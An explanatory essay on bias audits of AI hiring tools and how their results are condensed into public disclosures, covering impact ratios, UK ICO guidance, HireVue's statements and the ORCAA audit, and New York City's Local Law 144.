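# Bias audits and other pre-deployment audits as evidence for AI transparency disclosures

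## What a bias audit is and how it supports a public explanation of an AI system

A bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system's results differ between groups of people, usually by sex and by race or ethnicity. Organisations run these audits on systems that make or shape decisions about people, and they increasingly publish some account of the results. This account, called a transparency disclosure, can be an explainability statement (a public document on how, when and why an organisation uses an AI system, including how it tests for bias), a summary of the audit, a system card (a developer's report on a model and its testing) or an entry in a public register. Readers seldom have the underlying data, so whether they learn anything true about the system's fairness depends on what the auditor tested and how much of the result the organisation published.

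### One hiring tool, four kinds of document

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview. The company that sells the tool is the vendor, and the employer, which uses it on real people, is the deployer.

In a bias audit, an auditor groups applicants by sex or ethnicity and compares the percentage of each group that the tool recommended. The auditor may use real applicants from the employer's records (historical data) or CVs that do not come from real use of the tool (test data).

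An internal assessment is a review by the vendor's or the employer's own staff. It may include a bias test, or it may cover only how people built and governed the tool. The audit toolkit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has an example of a governance check. *Discrimination and bias* includes a control that fairness has been "a primary consideration" throughout design, development and deployment. A reviewer could assess this control from design papers and interviews without counting how many women the tool recommended.

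In an impact assessment, the organisation works out in advance whom the system could harm, how, and what it will do about it. Data protection law has its own version, the data protection impact assessment. According to the ICO's *Documentation*, an organisation must always carry one out for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Before launch, an impact assessment consists of predictions and plans. It may commit the employer to a bias audit without showing that one has been done.

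The transparency disclosure is what the employer or vendor then publishes on its website, and it is probably all an applicant will ever see. The other documents all count as pre-deployment audits if staff finish them before the tool is used on real applicants. So "we audited the tool before launch" could mean a comparison of selection rates, a review of design documents or a list of foreseen risks.

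### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The arithmetic of a hiring audit is simple. Say the tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and recommends 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects:

- men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- women: 40 / 100 = 0.40

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The men are the most selected group, so their ratio is 1, and the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

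Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the intention. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio here is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag it. If the tool had recommended 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. That one applicant can change the result is a good reason to treat the rule as a prompt for further investigation rather than a final judgment.

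The impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool recommended the right people. Suppose that 50 of the men and 60 of the women could do the job, and that everyone the tool recommended was among them. The tool then missed none of the capable men and a third of the capable women (20 of 60), but the impact ratio is still 0.80. An auditor would have to compare error rates between the groups to detect the problem, and that requires an independent measure of who could do the job.

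A British employer also cannot use the American threshold to prove that its system is legal. The ICO's *What about fairness bias and discrimination* calls it "a complex task" to demonstrate that an AI system does not discriminate unlawfully under the Equality Act 2010, and treats that task as additional to an organisation's duties under data protection law.

### The fairness explanation in the UK guidance

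The ICO's guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), sets out in some detail how test results should inform an explanation to the people affected. The most relevant part, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

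A fairness explanation should tell people what steps the organisation took, and continues to take, to keep its AI decisions generally unbiased and equitable. It should also let individuals understand whether the organisation treated them equitably. The ICO wants this partly to build trust and partly so that people can challenge a decision if they conclude from the explanation that they were treated unfairly.

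The steps fall under four headings:

- *Dataset fairness* concerns whether the data for training and testing are representative, relevant and accurately measured.
- *Design fairness* concerns the choice of target and inputs. For the CV tool, one would ask whether "resembles the people we hired before" is a sound stand-in for "will do the job well", and whether any input works as a hidden proxy for sex.
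- *Outcome fairness* concerns discriminatory or inequitable effects on people's lives. Here the organisation should state which formal definition of fairness it chose, and why.
- *Implementation fairness* concerns the recruiters, who need enough training neither to lean too heavily on the tool's scores nor to disregard them out of distrust.

A bias audit bears mainly on outcome fairness. Its results belong under the item in the guidance that covers initial and ongoing fairness testing, self-assessment and external validation. The ICO suggests that an organisation could present such results by showing that "different groups of people receive similar outcomes", or by showing that protected characteristics played no part. The second does not guarantee the first, because a tool that never receives an applicant's sex can still recommend fewer women, for instance by marking down gaps in employment.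 Comparing selection rates would reveal that disparity, which a check that the input fields leave out sex would miss.

An audit is less useful for the individual half of the explanation. A rejected woman who reads that the impact ratio was 0.80 learns nothing about her own case. The ICO suggests a counterfactual that considers whether someone with similar characteristics but a different gender or ethnicity would have received the same decision. Testing this requires changing her application, or applications like hers, and running the tool again.

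All of this requires records. The ICO lists those an organisation may need to keep, but notes that not every organisation will need all of them. For fairness, they include the source and purpose of the data, how the data represent the people the decisions will concern, and how staff examined the data for bias. The list also covers the chosen performance measures, error rates by group, test results, the monitoring schedule, and a log of changes between versions of the model. The version log is easy to overlook, but an audit result applies to the version the auditor tested, and without the log nobody can tell whether that version is still in use.

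Some of the evidence has to be produced before there is a model to audit. The ICO's *Collect and pre-process your data in an explanation-aware manner* recommends having a domain expert assess whether the data are sufficiently representative, and considering how far they reflect past discrimination, whether through race itself or through a proxy such as postcode. Staff should document this work as they do it so it can go into the fairness explanation later.

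An employer that bought its tool will have few of these records. The ICO advises buyers to consider asking for documentation on the demographic groups in the training data, any bias the vendor has detected or that could emerge, and any fairness testing already done.

The guidance is good practice and not law. It came out in May 2020, according to *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance* by Hackston (2021), an ICO policy officer. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that it is not a statutory code of practice. It now carries a notice that it is under review and may change because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

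The ICO (2026) announced on 29 May that its work for 2026/27 would include an AI code of practice. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the code will be statutory and will also cover automated decision-making. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its products on both subjects as forthcoming. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, shows separate guidance on automated decision-making and profiling as due in winter 2026 but does not include *Explaining decisions made with AI*. For now, an organisation that writes a fairness explanation works from a 2020 text that its publisher has marked as subject to change.

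### How explainability statements began

On 20 September 2021, sixteen months after the guidance came out, the digital health company Healthily (2021) applied it by publishing a non-technical account of why and how its symptom checker app uses AI. It had help from the consultancy Best Practice AI, the law firm Simmons & Simmons and the barrister Jacob Turner. Healthily announced the account as the first such statement that the ICO had reviewed. In the same announcement, the ICO said only that Healthily had received feedback, that the published statement "reflects that input", and that the regulator welcomed it as an example of how to apply the guidance. This wording does not suggest that the ICO tested the symptom checker or vouched for its results.

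On 31 March 2022, HireVue (2022), a vendor of video interviews and assessments, published what it called the first explainability statement in the HR industry. The same advisers worked on it, and the ICO again reviewed the text. HireVue presented the statement "together with previously commissioned independent audits" as a source of meaningful information about the logic of its technology.

The consultancy Best Practice AI writes in *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* that clients "will have already invested" in audits, such as a bias audit. The client then documents its internal processes, the outside team flags gaps for future improvement, and the client publishes the statement. The firm concedes that a statement can propose improvements but "cannot make them happen". Since the firm sells this service, that concession deserves more weight than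 its list of benefits. It also means that the quality of the fairness evidence depends on work done before drafting starts, and a law firm's help in describing a weak audit does not improve it.

### From the test to the reader

An auditor tests the CV tool and writes a report on the result, someone condenses the report into a public summary, and a reader may or may not find that summary. Information can be lost at each step.

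The auditor examines one version of the tool, on one set of data, under chosen conditions. Results can also change when a test is repeated. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently across attempts. An auditor who ran such a tool once could report an impact ratio that a second run would not reproduce.

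To calculate a bias audit's results, the auditor must know which group each person belongs to and what would count as a fair outcome. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge key findings*, on a UK grant scheme that gave over £465,000 to projects against AI bias, reports that organisations face practical, ethical and regulatory difficulties when they try to collect demographic data, and that they lack guidance on how to select a fairness metric. If nobody recorded an applicant's sex or ethnicity, the auditor cannot include that applicant in a comparison by group.

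A ratio of 0.80 in an audit report could be based on 200 applicants or 20,000. It could describe one job or an average over many jobs, some with far lower ratios. If the report omits the counts and the breakdown by job, people who rely on the report later can't recover them.

Companies have good reason to simplify an audit report when they summarize it for the public. The ICO wants fairness explanations to be "appropriately simplified and concise". In its 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, it also warns against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms". But a summary such as "independent experts tested our tool and found no adverse impact" is short because it omits the audit date, the version tested, the data used and the groups compared. Some lawmakers no longer let companies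 decide whether to publish. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publication of a summary.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that people often do not know that an organisation is using AI in a way that affects them. Someone who does not know about the tool has no reason to look for a statement about it. The committee also found that deployers often have fewer resources than developers and are not in the best position to identify risks. An employer that copies its vendor's fairness summary onto its own website may therefore be no better able to assess it than the applicants are.

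### Fairness of the model, the decision process and the outcome

Even a perfectly reported audit result covers only what the auditor measured, which in hiring is often the tool's recommendations. The ICO's *Definitions* distinguishes a model's output, which may be a prediction, a recommendation or a classification, from the decision. With a "human in the loop", a person considers the output along with other information and then decides.

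The impact ratio for the whole process can differ from the model's ratio. Suppose recruiters interview 40 of the 50 men and 24 of the 40 women whom the tool recommended. Each group started with 100 people, so the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60, but the employer could still truthfully publish the model's ratio of 0.80. Recruiters can also reduce the disparity. If they interviewed 40 of the recommended men and all 40 recommended women, the ratio for the whole process would be 1, even though the model's ratio would still be 0.80.

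Whether the outcome is fair to people also depends on who gets the job, how a rejection affects them, and whether anyone will correct a mistake. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?*, fairness concerns both how an organisation processes personal data and the results of that processing. The ICO adds that fairness in data protection law is "broader than discrimination" and can depend too much on context to be settled by technical approaches alone. An applicant whose CV the tool misread, and who can find nobody to review the rejection, has a grievance even if men and women pass at identical rates. An employer that writes "our hiring is fair" based on the tool's 0.80 has evidence only about the model. To support the claim for the rest of its hiring, it would need to count interviews and job offers and hear from applicants.

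## Choosing an assessment that can support the public claim

An employer that commissions an audit first and writes its public statement afterwards will be tempted to claim more than the auditor measured. It can avoid this by drafting the sentence first and asking what evidence would make it true, while there is still time to order a different assessment. For the CV tool, the employer might want to publish any of these:

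1. We test the tool for bias.
2. The tool passed the four-fifths rule.
3. The tool recommended women at 80% of the rate for men.
4. The tool complies with Local Law 144.
5. The tool is fair and unbiased.

The five claims need different evidence, and no audit can establish the fifth as written, but an applicant could easily read them all as the same reassurance.

### Testing for bias and passing a test

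A process review is enough to support the claim "we test for bias". The reviewer reads the testing procedure, checks dated records to see whether staff followed it for the version now in use, and asks what they did after a bad result. The claim is easy to support because it covers only whether the company tests, so a company could truthfully publish it about a tool that failed every test.

To write that the tool passed, the employer needs outcome statistics (selection rates or scores by group) and a complete rule for what counts as a pass, which takes more than the name of the test. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), an auditing firm's report on HireVue, sets out how HireVue applied the four-fifths rule at the time. HireVue treated an impact ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant problem if the sample had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall,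 and it treated a ratio below 0.8 in a small sample as inconclusive. It also ran a z-test, which estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a gap that large. It withheld an assessment only if the gap was both practically and statistically significant. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it advised employers not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone, and worked on monitoring, mitigation or collecting more data.

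Suppose a tool passes 25 of 50 men and 19 of 50 women. The impact ratio is 0.76, but the z-score is about 1.2, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the result is inconclusive. If the tool passes 250 of 500 men and 190 of 500 women, the ratio is still 0.76, but the z-score is about 3.8 and HireVue would have withheld the assessment. A reader who knows only that the vendor "uses the four-fifths rule" cannot tell how the vendor would treat either result.

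In a code audit, the auditor examines the software and data directly and can check whether the vendor's safeguards work. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes a code audit of pymetrics, another hiring vendor, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined documentation, data and source code for seven models, some picked at random from recent clients, and generated artificial data to stress-test the code. They established that the modelling process met a legal bar for non-discrimination, but did not disclose the bias statistics of the finished models. Pymetrics could therefore cite the audit as good evidence about its process, but not about the size of any gap between groups.

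A paired test suits an employer that wants to claim the tool ignores a particular characteristic. The tester submits two applications that are identical except for one detail. Researchers have used this method on human recruiters by switching white-sounding and African American-sounding names on résumés, and Brookings cites their work as evidence of significant human bias. If the CV tool gave both versions the same score, the employer could write that changing the name did not change the result. That result would not rule out proxies such as employment gaps, because both versions of the CV would share them.

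### Stating the size of a difference

The third sentence gives readers a number, which is more informative than "passed", but the number means little unless they know which population it covers. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, the audit summary for a tool that grades applicants, specifies that the data cover US residents who applied for jobs in the greater New York City area between September 2025 and February 2026. The auditors used only the five job profiles with the most applications and left out people who gave no sex or race or gave conflicting answers. Readers can therefore tell that the finding of no disparate impact does not extend to jobs with fewer applications or to other cities.

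The employer's cut-off matters just as much. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024) includes an adaptability score that sorts applicants for internships and graduate jobs into three tiers. DCI calculated impact ratios at both boundaries. For an employer that rejects only the bottom tier, the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group was 0.82. For one that advances only the top tier, the ratio was 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.77 for people of two or more races. Using the same software, an employer could publish "no group fell below four-fifths" under the first policy but not under the second. These ratios average the results of several employers.

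If the employer also wants to claim that the tool selects on merit, it also needs a validity study, which compares the tool's scores with an independent measure such as later job performance.

### Complying with a law

pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a public audit summary, moves directly from the company's annual audit under Local Law 144 to the conclusion that it "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". This overstates what an audit can do. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, written for prospective customers in 2026, lists four things the law asks of the employer: having a current bias audit on file, publishing the results, giving candidates ten days' notice and offering an alternative assessment on request. A vendor's audit helps with the first. The employer has to do the rest, so the claim is really about the employer's conduct, and it needs a legal review of how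 the employer uses the tool as well as an audit in the form the law prescribes.

Even full compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 is weak evidence about fairness. In a footnote to DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), the auditors write that a number of the law's requirements "are not aligned to contemporary adverse impact analysis practices" and that they followed these requirements only to comply with the law. Compliance with one city's law also does not show that the employer has met its duties under other applicable laws.

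### Why "fair" needs a definition first

Suppose an auditor has perfect data on a hundred men and a hundred women who apply for a job. By a measure everyone accepts, 60 of the men and 40 of the women can do it. Tool A recommends exactly those people. It makes no mistakes, but its impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Tool B recommends 50 men and 50 women. Its impact ratio is 1, but even at its most accurate it must pass over ten capable men and recommend ten women who cannot do the job.

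Someone who thinks fairness means treating equally capable people alike will choose A as the fair tool. Someone who thinks the 60 to 40 split itself results from unequal access to training, and that employers should not pass that inequality on, may choose B. They agree about every number in the audit, so a larger sample or a better auditor would not settle their disagreement. Whenever the groups differ in their share of capable people, no tool can both select from them at equal rates and avoid all errors.

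An auditor can therefore check a tool against a definition of fairness but cannot derive that definition from the data. HireVue concedes in *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring*, a page for the public, that "no one definition of 'fairness' actually exists". An interviewee in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) recalled a conference session on 26 definitions of bias in machine learning.

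I don't expect applicants to take "fair" to mean only that a tool meets the four-fifths rule, even if that is the conventional definition in hiring, because even the companies that sell these tools have been more cautious. When Fortune (2019) asked about the rule, Polli of pymetrics called it a "minimum standard for avoiding bias", and HireVue described it as the legal standard but added that "there are broader questions about fairness".

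Once the employer picks a definition, the fifth sentence turns into one of the earlier ones. "The tool is fair" becomes "among last year's applicants, women and men passed at similar rates", which outcome statistics can confirm or refute. Interviews with people the tool affects can show which harms the definition should cover. Even with a definition, the employer still cannot support "unbiased", because the word implies a result for every group, and ORCAA notes that employers often do not collect data on disability or religion.

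### HireVue's 2025 statement, claim by claim

HireVue sells recorded interviews and online games that employers use to screen applicants. For an interview, software transcribes the applicant's answers, a language model converts the transcript into numbers, and another model turns those numbers into scores for competencies such as communication. The scoring does not use the applicant's face, voice or surroundings. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes this process at length and makes fairness claims that range from modest to very broad.

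HireVue says it tests a competency model for adverse impact after a customer chooses it and before any real candidate takes the assessment. If one ethnic group passes at a significantly lower rate, staff look for inputs that are strongly related to ethnicity but contribute little to the model's performance, and adjust them. These steps are specific enough that a process reviewer could check each one against the company's records.

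HireVue only partly explains its claim that all models "must pass all our adverse impact tests". It names the four-fifths rule, Cohen's d (the gap between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations), Fisher's exact test (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the number of candidates who pass) and a two-standard-deviation test. Apart from the four-fifths threshold, it does not say what result counts as a pass, how large the samples are or what happens when two tests disagree.

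On the size of group differences, HireVue gives no selection rates, impact ratios or average score gaps. The numbers it does publish concern other matters:

- *Agreement with human raters.* In a study of 99,411 rated interview responses, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with experts' ratings. Squaring this gives 0.48, so the scores account for roughly half of the variation in the ratings. It is evidence that the models imitate the raters fairly well, but not that the raters could predict job performance. HireVue also writes that the scores resemble expert evaluations "without the unconscious biases", which the correlation cannot support, because a model that had copied the raters' biases could correlate with them just as strongly.
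- *Transcription errors.* The transcription software got 7 to 10% of words wrong across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, against 15 to 30% for the alternatives. HireVue does not identify the group with the 10% rate, whose members would have had about 40% more errors than those at 7%. For non-native speakers it reports that the software beat its competitors but gives no figure.
- *The people in the rating study.* Women made up 51% of the sample, Black applicants 20% and people over 40 15%, and three quarters of the sample came from North America. A varied sample makes a comparison between groups possible, but HireVue leaves out the comparison.

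The omission is odd because the statement contains a usable definition of bias. In discussing its data, HireVue distinguishes group differences, meaning differences in scores, from bias, meaning "differential accuracy by demographic classes". Readers could judge the models by that standard if HireVue had broken down its correlation of 0.69 by group.

Outcome statistics did exist. In January 2023, HireVue announced that it had engaged DCI Consulting Group (DCI) to audit its algorithms for Local Law 144 (HireVue, 2023). In the version of the audit posted by the drug company Pfizer, DCI reports an impact ratio of 0.87 for Asian applicants on the communication score, based on 9,244 Asian and 12,806 White applicants. The figure is limited because it pools several employers, but it directly measures how much the groups differed. The 2025 statement mentions annual third-party audits but gives none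 of their results.

HireVue makes its broadest claims on the weakest support. It writes that using its interviews "leads to more fair and equitable treatment of demographic groups", and that its external audits "have confirmed a very high level of fairness". It lists four kinds of audit:

- ORCAA's review of the technology and its effects on different stakeholders;
- a review by Landers Workforce Science of the psychological measurement;
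- an unnamed audit firm's review of procedures, in which HireVue exceeded the standards in eight areas out of ten and met them in two;
- continuing audits of how it measures bias, by its own staff and yearly by outsiders.

Good procedures and sound psychological measurement make a fair outcome more likely, but they don't measure whether the outcome is fair. ORCAA's is the only audit in the list that HireVue quotes on fairness.

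HireVue reasonably asks readers to compare its product with ordinary hiring. Brookings cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change over 25 years in hiring discrimination against African Americans. But evidence that human recruiters are biased does not show that a particular tool is less biased. Someone would have to put comparable applicants through both the tool and ordinary hiring, then compare the results.

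HireVue's wording has at least become more careful. In the edition of its *Explainability Statement* with a 2022 copyright date, the company claimed to "detect and avoid or mitigate any bias with great accuracy". The corresponding passage in 2025 refers to "minimizing the potential for bias".

HireVue also leaves employers several decisions that affect whether the result is fair. According to the *AI Readiness Guide*, the employer sets the score thresholds and pass/fail criteria. DCI's figures for adaptability show that moving the threshold can push a group below four-fifths, so a vendor's pre-launch test holds only for the thresholds it assumed. The employer also decides on disability accommodation requests, makes the hiring decision and handles challenges to it. After launch, HireVue can check for adverse impact only if the employer supplies demographic data, so if an employer relies on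 the statement but never sends the data, nobody is checking the tool for bias on that employer's applicants.

### The ORCAA audit and "work as advertised"

ORCAA, the firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue in April and May 2020 and completed its report that December. The audit covered one use case, ready-made assessments that scored early-career applicants, including students, on eight competencies. The employer ranked candidates by score, invited the highest to an interview, rejected the lowest and sent the rest to a human reviewer. ORCAA states that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The audit did not cover custom assessments, which can predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews.

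ORCAA's method was closer to a process review with interviews than to a statistical audit. ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue then placed the concerns on a grid, picked the most pressing and planned how to address them. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data.

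This approach revealed problems that a table of impact ratios would probably have missed. HireVue referred about 5% of videos to human reviewers because the videos had too little content to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the referral rate differed by ethnicity. A main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA does not report what scores the candidates then received, and some may have received a low score instead of a human review.

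ORCAA also raised the question of who drops out. HireVue found suggestive evidence in its records that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it. An impact ratio calculated only from completed assessments would leave out the people who dropped out.

ORCAA's first main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and posed no operational risks for clients that ORCAA could find. ORCAA also concluded that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, while upholding fair hiring standards, but it published no selection rates. It accepted HireVue's assurances about the remedies without validating them.

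HireVue (2021) announced the results on 12 January. It quoted the finding but replaced "The" with its own name in brackets, so readers could mistake a statement about the audited assessments for one about HireVue's assessments in general. The announcement disclosed that ORCAA had audited an early-career assessment, which HireVue called "a representative use case". On the same day, HireVue's chief data scientist described the case as both "representative" and "complex and challenging" in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021). Both texts omitted ORCAA's caution that the case might not be representative.

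Within weeks, Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who had read the report, accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that the audit had broadly verified the absence of bias (*The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, 2021). The audit had not examined HireVue's most criticized products, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. Engler could not quote the report because HireVue required anyone who downloaded it to agree not to share it. In the Brookings paper, Engler added that under clear standards the exercise might not qualify as an audit, only as "a case study or review".

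Others in the field agreed. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms, told The Markup that HireVue had turned "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral". Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that reports like those from HireVue and pymetrics were not audits.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the company had mischaracterised the results. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Zuloaga said the case had "substantial overlap with the assessments most HireVue candidates go through". Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, credited the company as a pioneer and thought it seemed sincere.

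O'Neil declined to comment. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue had released the results should be seen in light of the lack of legal standards for audits. The report commends HireVue for volunteering when most companies get no independent audit.

Both sides are partly right about whether the audited assessment was "representative". It may well have shared most of its questions and models with other HireVue products, as Zuloaga argued, but this employer used it in an unusual way. The critics are right about the quotation, though, because ORCAA's work supports a narrower claim, that HireVue had a reasonable testing process for one product and took advice on improving it. "Work as advertised" is a poor summary even of that, because it makes HireVue's advertising the standard without specifying what the advertising promised.

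HireVue has since changed the product that ORCAA's finding described, removing facial analysis from its assessments and replacing its language model. In 2026, the *AI Readiness Guide* still quotes that finding first when it answers whether HireVue has been independently audited for bias.

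## Finding out what the law requires to be tested and published

HireVue could largely decide what its explainability statement would report. An employer that hires in New York City has less freedom, because Local Law 144 sets a minimum for what must be tested and published. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had written detailed rules and postponed the start twice.

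### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are systems based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

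If an employer gives the CV tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and references 30% each, the law covers that use. It would not cover a second employer that used the same software on the same applicants but gave the three criteria equal weight and never let the score overrule a recruiter. Applicants have no way of seeing which weights an employer uses.

The law covers early screening even when a person makes the final choice. But DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because nobody has yet applied for a specific job. The job must also be at a New York City office at least part time, or be remote but tied to one, unless an employment agency in the city is using the tool.

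The duties fall on employers and employment agencies. A vendor may have an independent auditor audit its product, and many employers will want it to, but if no audit exists, the employer, not the vendor, has broken the law.

### What the auditor must calculate

The employer needs an independent audit no more than a year old whenever it uses the tool. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, have their own figures. The categories, which don't include age or disability, are those that US employers already report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

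For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above it, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for getting an interview is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. The rule requires only the first calculation, but an auditor may add the second because the rule sets minimum requirements.

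The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must include a justification for the exclusion, the group's size, and its selection or scoring rate. People whose sex or race is unknown are also left out of the calculations, and the summary must include their number.

The data rules matter a good deal for a tool that has not yet launched, because audits use historical data by default and an employer using the tool for the first time has none. That employer may rely on other employers' historical data or on test data. An existing user may rely on data pooled from multiple employers only if it gave the auditor its own records, and may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer with three years of adequate records may not use test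 data.

DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and no standard for test data, and it doesn't require the employers whose data is pooled to have hired for similar jobs. A company can therefore comply when it first uses a tool to hire nurses by relying on an audit based on other companies' sales applicants.

### What employers must publish and tell candidates

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or a clearly labelled link to one. The summary has to include:

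- the date of the audit, and the source and an explanation of the data;
- the number of people in each category and the number whose category is unknown;
- the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios;
- the date on which the employer began using the tool.

The posting must stay up for at least six months after the tool's last use. The required contents don't include the software version or any evidence that high scorers do the job well, so an employer would have to volunteer that information.

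The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Someone who lives in New Jersey and applies for a job in Manhattan has no right to this notice. The notice names the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. It can be posted on the careers page and need not mention a particular job. On written request, the employer must also disclose what type of data it collects, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, unless its website already does so.

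The notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but nothing in DCWP's final rule "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process". The employer may refuse a request unless some other law, such as disability law, entitles the candidate to an accommodation. Descriptions of the law often get this wrong. HireVue's guide for customers lists an alternative assessment on request among the employer's duties, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to opt out by requesting an alternative process or an accommodation.

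### No pass mark

One worked example in the rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 3 of 12 Asian women. The Asian women's impact ratio is therefore 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, far below four-fifths. Groups this small provide little evidence about any real tool, but the example shows that DCWP attaches no consequence to a low ratio, and the employer may keep using the tool because it has had the audit done.

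DCWP confirms in its answers to common questions that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP checks whether an audit exists, but it refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights and so does not decide whether the tool discriminates.

The fines are for failing to audit, publish or notify. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Missing notices are separate violations, so the total could go higher. Even that may be small compared with what a discrimination lawsuit would cost a large employer, and this comparison affects how employers behave.

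### Null compliance

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents that the law requires. At least one student searched the website and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of each of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

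Researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers from a pilot search for published audits, which probably raised the publication rate.

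Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered only the 18 that posted audits (5% of the total), every covered employer had posted one, but if it covered 180, nine in ten had not. The students' findings are consistent with either case. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no documents and cannot tell whether the employer was required to post any.

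They list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence, several of which are lawful. The employer may not use such a tool, or may not have heard of the law. It may have decided that its use of the tool falls outside the definition, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit done and chosen to withhold it. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the students could not see because they submitted no applications. Or the documents may be online but hard to find.

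Whether an employer must publish an audit depends heavily on how the law defines a covered tool. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer published an audit under a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

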